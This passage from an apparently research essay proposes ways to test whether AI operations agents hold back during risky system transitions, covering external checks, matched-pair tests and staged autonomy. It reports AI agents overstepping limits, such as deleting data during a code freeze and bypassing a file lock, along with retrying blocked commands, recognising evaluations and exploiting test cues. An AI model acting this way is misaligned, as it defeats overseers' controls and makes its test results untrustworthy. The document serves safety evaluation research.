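With many variables, the guarantee is of little use for any realistic number of steps. Real systems may do better than this worst case because their variables tend to move together.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to agents that must do useful work as well as avoid catastrophe, and whose actions permanently change what happens next. Average regret per step still approaches zero, as does the share of steps on which the agent asks for help. The bound on regret still weakens sharply as the number of variables grows.

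This approach needs no definition of a transition. An agent would ask often during its first start-ups, because they look unfamiliar, and less often once it had seen many. It would stop asking about routine software upgrades and begin asking about strange conditions in the steady state.

Local generalisation fails, however, when two situations give similar instrument readings but differ in how dangerous they are. The Texas City column with a false level reading resembled a normal start-up, and the reboiler at Geismar would have looked the same to an agent whether it held nitrogen or propane. The model also assumes that the mentor answers at once. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes uses should have a mentor who is almost always safe, but the experiments on people taking over from automation give little reason to expect an operator who has just joined a difficult transition to be that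 safe.

### What external limits catch and miss

An external limit can check the system's state at the moment an action takes effect, which an agent can't do through more reasoning. Zheng and colleagues compared three such checks in a real database, using prepared commands and changes timed to arrive just before each command took effect. Without a check, 45.5% of the commands made an unsafe change. Each check reduced this to zero for the dangers it covered, but the checks differed in how much harmless work they blocked and in how they handled five dangers missing from the rules.

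| The check blocks the command if | Harmless changes that caused a block | Commands completed safely | Unforeseen dangers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything in the monitored data has changed | 100% | 29.0% | 3 of 5 |
| The record itself has changed | 80% | 38.1% | 3 of 5 |
| A condition for safety no longer holds | 0% | 74.4% | 0 of 5 |

A rule that stops an agent whenever a system is in transition resembles the first check. In a test with 16 other programs making changes, 70% of which were harmless, agents safely completed only 3.5% of their commands under that check, compared with 77.8% under the third check, which tests safety conditions. A busy service would probably have to abandon such a rule. The third check resembles the nuclear industry's conditions for entering a new mode, and it works only as well as its list of conditions. For example, it allowed an agent to delete a file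 that another program had just begun to use, because nobody had listed that condition. Broader checks are a sensible default when nobody knows all the conditions, at least for actions that can wait.

Training agents to hold back could cover some of these gaps. An agent that reads widely might notice an expired approval or an engineer's message about an unfinished repair, even if no one had written a rule about it. But the agent can miss anything that changes after it last looks, and its caution may disappear when the developer updates the model. The agent can also fail despite clear instructions, as the deletion during Replit's code freeze showed.

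The two methods can also help each other. Zheng and colleagues tested how four small models responded after a check had blocked a command that was no longer safe. When the message reported only a version change and showed a possibly outdated copy of the data, the models tried again 48.2% of the time. Showing the current data instead lowered this to 26.6%. Adding that a safety condition had failed lowered it to 5.2%, and naming the condition lowered it to 1.6%. Fewer attempts leave fewer chances for one to get past an imperfect check. If the models kept retrying at these rates, there would be about 1.9 unsafe attempts per incident with the vaguest message and 1.02 with the clearest.

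This result is also the closest to a direct test of whether agents hold back after conditions change. It suggests that they do so much more reliably when another program tells them what has changed. Training could therefore reward agents for stopping after a clear refusal, which is easier to score than restraint in an ambiguous transition.

Combining an agent's own judgment with an external check adds less protection if both rely on the same information. An agent and an external check that used the faulty level transmitter at Texas City would both have classed the column as safe. The external check needs its own measurement.

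## How to test an agent's regime-awareness

A direct test of regime-awareness would give an agent the same task twice, once while the system is steady and once during a transition, and compare how much the agent holds back. Holding back could mean asking a person, waiting, moving to a safe holding point or using only reversible actions. Simulators suit this test because a tester can return to the same moment as often as needed, and mistakes hurt nobody.

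### Matched pairs in a plant and a cloud service

The two runs in a pair have the same task, tools, instructions and random seed (the number that fixes a simulator's chance events), and differ only in regime. In the cloud service, the task might be to free space on a nearly full database server. In the steady run, every old record has a copy elsewhere, so the agent can delete some. In the transition run, a migration is half done and the server holds the only copy. In the plant, the task might be to correct a low temperature in a distillation column. Adding a little heat is right in the steady run, but in the transition run the column is filling with its outlet shut, and heat could make it overflow.

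Some transitions in the test should be irrelevant to the task, such as the migration of an unrelated database. Otherwise, an agent could get a perfect score by holding back during every transition.

The simplest way to score the test is to count pairs. Suppose an agent holds back only in the transition twin in 40 of 100 pairs, only in the steady twin in 8, and behaves the same way in both twins in the other 52. If the regime made no difference, the 48 mismatched pairs would split about evenly, and chance would produce a split this uneven less than once in 100,000 tests. Language models vary from run to run, so each twin needs several runs. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) ran each of 218 tasks 8 to 13 times normally and 15 to 25 times with a fault, for a total of 6,814 runs, so a test of this size is practical.

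For the plant, a tester could start from plantbench, a library of simulated plants described in *A Plantwide Simulation Library for Control-Oriented Design* (Territo, Briceno-Mena and Romagnoli, 2026). It stores every setting of a run in a plain file and computes a short code from the file, so other groups can check that they have the same case. The example plant's disturbances include colder feed and changes in throughput but no start-up, which the tester would have to add. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) have already connected language-model agents to simulations of a mixing unit and a reactor in *From Detection to Action*. Their software checks each plan against the plant's safety rules before carrying it out. If the agents find no valid plan in time, a safety fallback takes over.

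For the cloud service, the closest existing system is *SRE-Marathon*, which gives every agent the same schedule of faults and records a run without an agent for comparison. Its faults begin only between the agent's turns, so it would need some transitions that begin after the agent has read the system's state and before its command takes effect. It would also need many schedules, because Tian and colleagues found that the same agent scored 7.3, 17.0 and 20.1 out of 100 on three different schedules.

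### Varying the transition

Transitions should differ in four ways:

| | Plant | Cloud service |
|---|---|---|
| Announced or not | The control system labels the column "StartingUp", or still labels it "Operating" | The migration is in the deployment record, or an engineer forgot to enter it |
| Abrupt or gradual | A pump trips, or the feed's composition drifts for a day | A server crashes, or spare capacity shrinks for a week |
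| External or caused by the agent | The power fails, or the agent stops a feed pump | Customers' demand surges, or the agent restarts a program |
| Familiar or held out of training | A normal start-up, or a restart after an abandoned one | A routine upgrade, or a kind of recovery the agent has never met |

These make 16 combinations, or 32 across the two systems. Ten pairs for each combination come to 640 runs, before any repeats.

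Tests of gradual transitions need long runs. In Territo and colleagues' simulations, when the amount of an unreactive substance in the feed increased, the plant changed so slowly that most of those runs had not settled after 25 hours. If a run stops before the harm appears, the tester will record a dangerous action as safe.

The tester needs to hold out whole kinds of transition, not just individual runs. Of Territo and colleagues' 2,016 runs, 82 ended in a lasting oscillation. A program that predicted this from each plant's design settings found 59 of the 82 when its training data included other runs of the same plant with the same disturbance, but only 14 when it didn't. A program that used the first 100 minutes of readings after the disturbance found 73 with those runs and 60 without them. The first program had mostly learned which combinations of plant and disturbance oscillate, while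 the second had learned to recognize the start of an oscillation. An outside tester rarely knows what a commercial model was trained on, so it is safest to write new transitions and keep them unpublished.

### Decoys and cases where waiting is dangerous

A decoy is a test case that looks turbulent although the system is steady. Clark and colleagues added two random two-minute disturbances every five minutes, and these would make good decoys in a healthy service. In a plant, a decoy could be feed that arrives ten degrees colder than usual, provided the controllers can absorb the change. The tester should first run each decoy without an agent to confirm that the main variables stay within their usual limits.

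The same check identifies cases where waiting is dangerous because the damage grows if nobody acts. Clark and colleagues created such a case, a metastable overload. They gave requests only 50 milliseconds to connect, allowed 30 retries, sent 3,000 requests a second and then briefly cut processing power. In the plant, the equivalent is the column that keeps filling while its outlet is shut.

### Five measures

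To judge a decision, the tester returns the simulator to the moment before it and reruns the case at each level of authority, for example full authority, reversible actions only, and approval for everything. The level with the smallest loss is the right one for that moment, whatever the regime is called. The measures are then:

1. Detection delay: the time from the start of the transition until the agent restricts itself.
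2. Harmful actions: the share of transition runs in which the agent does damage by acting without approval.
3. Needless restriction: the share of steady runs in which the agent holds back although full authority would have been best.
4. Fit: the average extra loss from the agent's chosen level of authority, compared with the best level. Zero is a perfect fit.
5. Time to resume: the time from the real end of the transition until the agent takes back full authority. An agent that does so too early should count as a failure, because otherwise the hastiest agent would score best.

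Missed transitions can distort the first measure. Tian and colleagues report the median detection time only for faults that the agent detected. On that basis, an agent that detects two of ten transitions, each after one minute, scores better than an agent that detects all ten, each after five minutes. Clark and colleagues instead record 30 minutes, the full time limit, for any run that times out. If the tester likewise records 30 minutes for each missed transition, the first agent averages 24.2 minutes and the second averages five.

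The tester also has to learn whether the agent believes the system is in transition without asking it directly, because the question would prompt the agent to look. It would be better to make a command for restricting itself available to the agent in both twins, and record when the agent uses it.

### Four arms

The same agent should face the same cases under four arrangements:

- full authority throughout;
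- restricted authority throughout;
- external limits that start and stop with the schedule of announced transitions;
- the agent's own judgement, with nothing to enforce it.

*AgentCheck* (2026) is a smaller-scale precedent that lets developers replay a fault with and without a remedy. Every arm of the test should use the same restriction, such as requiring a person to approve irreversible actions, so that the arms differ only in when the restriction applies and who applies it.

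Comparing the first two arms in transitions shows whether restriction helps. If it doesn't, better detection won't make the proposal work. The schedule will probably do at least as well as the agent in announced transitions, because software enforces it. The agent's judgement therefore needs to improve results in unannounced transitions, in transitions the agent causes, and in overloads where the schedule imposes a harmful restriction. If the fourth arm is no better than the third in these cases, a company could drop the agent's judgement and keep the schedule. A team with a dedicated detector could test it as a fifth arm.

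The results also depend on who plays the operator. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an experiment with customer-service agents whose success rates differed by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. An operator who answers instantly and correctly would make restricting the agent seem to have no drawbacks, so the tester should repeat the comparison with operators who take, say, two, ten and thirty minutes to answer and who sometimes approve a bad action.

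Results for one model may not hold for another. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) tested whether coding agents would bypass a file lock. After written project instructions prohibited this, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped completely, but Kimi K3 still did it sometimes.

### An example with invented scores

Suppose three agents each complete 100 steady runs and 100 transition runs. One always asks before acting, one never asks, and one tries to judge which regime the system is in. The operator always decides correctly but can be slow, and any delay longer than 30 minutes counts as 30. All the numbers are invented.

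| | Always cautious | Never cautious | Regime-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average detection delay | 0 minutes | 30 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Transition runs with a harmful action | 0 | 22 | 4 |
| Transition runs with harm from waiting | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Steady runs with needless restriction | 100 | 0 | 8 |
| Average time to resume | 30 minutes | 0 minutes | 5 minutes |

The regime-aware agent doesn't come first in any row. The always cautious agent has a perfect detection delay because it had already restricted itself when the transition began, and the never cautious agent counts as resuming at once because it never stopped. A company that chose its agent by any single row would choose one that ignores the regime.

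Fit does put the regime-aware agent first, but the result depends on what harm costs and how common transitions are. Let each harmful run cost 100 and each needless restriction cost 2:

| Average extra loss per run | Always cautious | Never cautious | Regime-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the test, where half the runs are transitions | 6.0 | 11.0 | 3.6 |
| In a system where 5% are transitions | 2.4 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
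| The same system, if harm costs 20 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The always-cautious agent scores higher than the never-cautious one in the test but lower in the real system, where most of its restrictions are needless. Regime-awareness brings no benefit if harm has a weight of only 20, or if harm keeps its original weight but the agent needlessly restricts itself in 40% of steady runs instead of 8%. Testers should therefore publish each measure separately, so that each operator can apply its own weights and its own share of transitions.

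### How many runs rare harm requires

If an agent completes 300 transition runs without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%, by the 3/*n* rule given earlier. This is because an agent with a 1% failure rate would have only about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of completing all 300 without a failure. For 99% confidence, the tester needs 459 failure-free runs.

A good agent can still fail this test, because an agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 300 runs. After a single failure, showing a rate below 1% takes about 473 runs in total. The tester should set the number of runs and the rule for extending them in advance, because anyone who keeps adding runs until the result looks good will eventually pass some bad agents.

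The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent examples of the transitions the agent will meet. Repeating ten kinds of transition thirty times each gives 300 runs but only ten independent examples. Even if the agent never fails, those runs show with 95% confidence only that it is unsafe in at most 26% of all kinds. Testing new kinds of transition is therefore more useful than repeating the same ones.

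Comparing full authority with restricted authority takes many more runs than testing whether one agent passes. If an agent does harm in 2% of transition runs with full authority and 1% with restricted authority, a tester needs about 2,300 runs under each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Using matched cases may reduce this number somewhat.

A clean record also depends on how hard the tester looked for harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises that when a study finds no harm, readers should ask how thorough its methods were and how long it followed the patients. A tester of an operations agent should inspect the simulated system itself, including its backups and standby equipment, rather than rely on alarms or the agent's report.

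### What simulators leave out

Real transitions are hard partly because of faults nobody thought to simulate, such as a transmitter that gives a believable false reading or a valve that leaks into a vessel on standby. Reconstructing past accidents in the simulator would help, though an agent may already know what went wrong from reading the investigation reports.

The best evidence on how much a test's realism matters comes from chatbots. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had new OpenAI models write the next reply in real past conversations, then compared the rate of misbehaviour with the rate after release. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The worst prediction was for what they call calculator hacking, which they predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies and found in 35.2.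 The largest errors arose mainly because the test environment, including its simulated tools, differed from the live one. With a perfect copy of the live environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

An operations agent depends on its tools far more than a chatbot does, so its real failure rate could be much higher even if the simulated rate is below 1%. The comparison between arms may be more reliable than the rate itself, because some of the simulator's errors affect every arm. A company could check its simulator by replaying transitions from its own records and comparing the simulated readings with the real ones.

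### Agents that recognise the test

An agent that knows it is being tested may behave unusually well, or it may be careless because nothing is at stake. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts as tests or real use. Given one transcript from a test and one from real use, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time. In each of the three closed-source families, the newest model did best. Li and colleagues recommend publishing such scores alongside safety results.

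Recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing a model's remarks about being tested had little effect on its answers, and others in which manipulating its awareness did change its behaviour. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports that suppressing one internal signal of test recognition moderately increased misaligned behaviour. Reading an agent's messages isn't enough to rule out that it has recognised a test. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports significant rates of test awareness that the model did not always put into words. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because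 the model it was testing seemed to recognise the evaluation.

Matched pairs can mislead because a half-finished migration with a tempting delete command looks more like a test than routine operation does. An agent that holds back when it suspects a test will do so mostly in the transition version, and this will look like regime-awareness. The tester should therefore measure the agent's suspicion in both versions. Decoys, which are steady runs that look dramatic, also help because an agent that reacts to drama will hold back in them too.

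Starting from real records can make a test more convincing. Lim and Neo cut real coding sessions partway through and had another AI model continue them as the user. When a judge compared transcripts with other real sessions, it picked the continuations as more realistic 42% of the time, the original sessions 43% of the time, and tests built from scratch 29% of the time. The agent suspected a test only five times in 900 continuations. Kimi K3 described one invented identifier as a "fake mocked value". An operations test could begin with a real steady-state log and continue into a simulated transition. However, Lim and Neo's continuations lasted at most three exchanges, and a simulation would be much harder to keep convincing through a six-hour start-up.

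### Cues that leak the answer

An agent can also pass by noticing features of the test itself. Clark and colleagues point out that in two earlier benchmarks, the agent could find the programs that introduced faults and switch them off. Timing can reveal the answer too. In Territo and colleagues' simulations, every disturbance begins at minute 30. This does no harm in their research, but in a test it would let an agent become cautious at that minute without detecting the disturbance.

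*When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) removes labels and markers that would reveal a fault, then checks that the fault still leaves a trace that a fault-free run lacks. An unannounced transition needs both steps, because labels would give it away and an agent could not detect it without a trace. A tester could also give another program only the file names, start times and task wording, and ask it which twin in each pair is the transition. If those details reveal nothing, the program should be right about 100 times in 200 unannounced pairs. More than about 114 correct answers would suggest a leak.

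### Staged trials in real systems

An agent that passes in simulation could then earn authority in stages. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) describes similar stages, from an assistant that only advises to a controller that acts by itself. Each stage has its own permitted tools, required evidence and approval checks. The thresholds here are suggestions, and a company should adjust them to how much harm the agent could do.

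| Stage | What the agent may do in a transition | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Report the regime and recommend actions, while people act | Move on after 300 transitions with no recommendation that would have caused serious harm, and with needless restriction in under 10% of steady periods |
| Reversible actions | Take actions it can undo in the time available, while software blocks the rest | Move on after 300 more transitions with no serious harm, no early return to full authority, and smaller losses than when people do the work |
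| Wider authority | Take named irreversible actions, at first on one machine or unit | Go back a stage after any serious harm or a new version of the model |

In the first stage, the agent should record its recommendation before it sees what people do, and reviewers should judge it without knowing whether it came from the agent or a person. Reviewers still have to guess what would have happened if people had followed the recommendation, so 300 error-free recommendations are weaker evidence than 300 error-free actions. Recommendations also can't show whether the agent can undo its own mistakes, so the second stage should include drills in which the agent has to reverse a change partway through.

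An agent should gain autonomy only for the kinds of transition it has handled. *Architecting AgentOps Needs CHANGE* (2026) recommends that a supervisor widen an agent's autonomy only in the specific contexts where it has proved reliable. A good record in software upgrades would not entitle an agent to delete data during a migration.

A plant unit that starts up four times a year would need 75 years to complete a stage. Fifty similar units could together complete it in 18 months if their owners shared records and used the same version of the agent, but the other 49 units' records would not reveal a flaw in one unit's instruments. Until the owners have such evidence, the agent should only give advice during start-ups, even if it has earned wider authority in the steady state.
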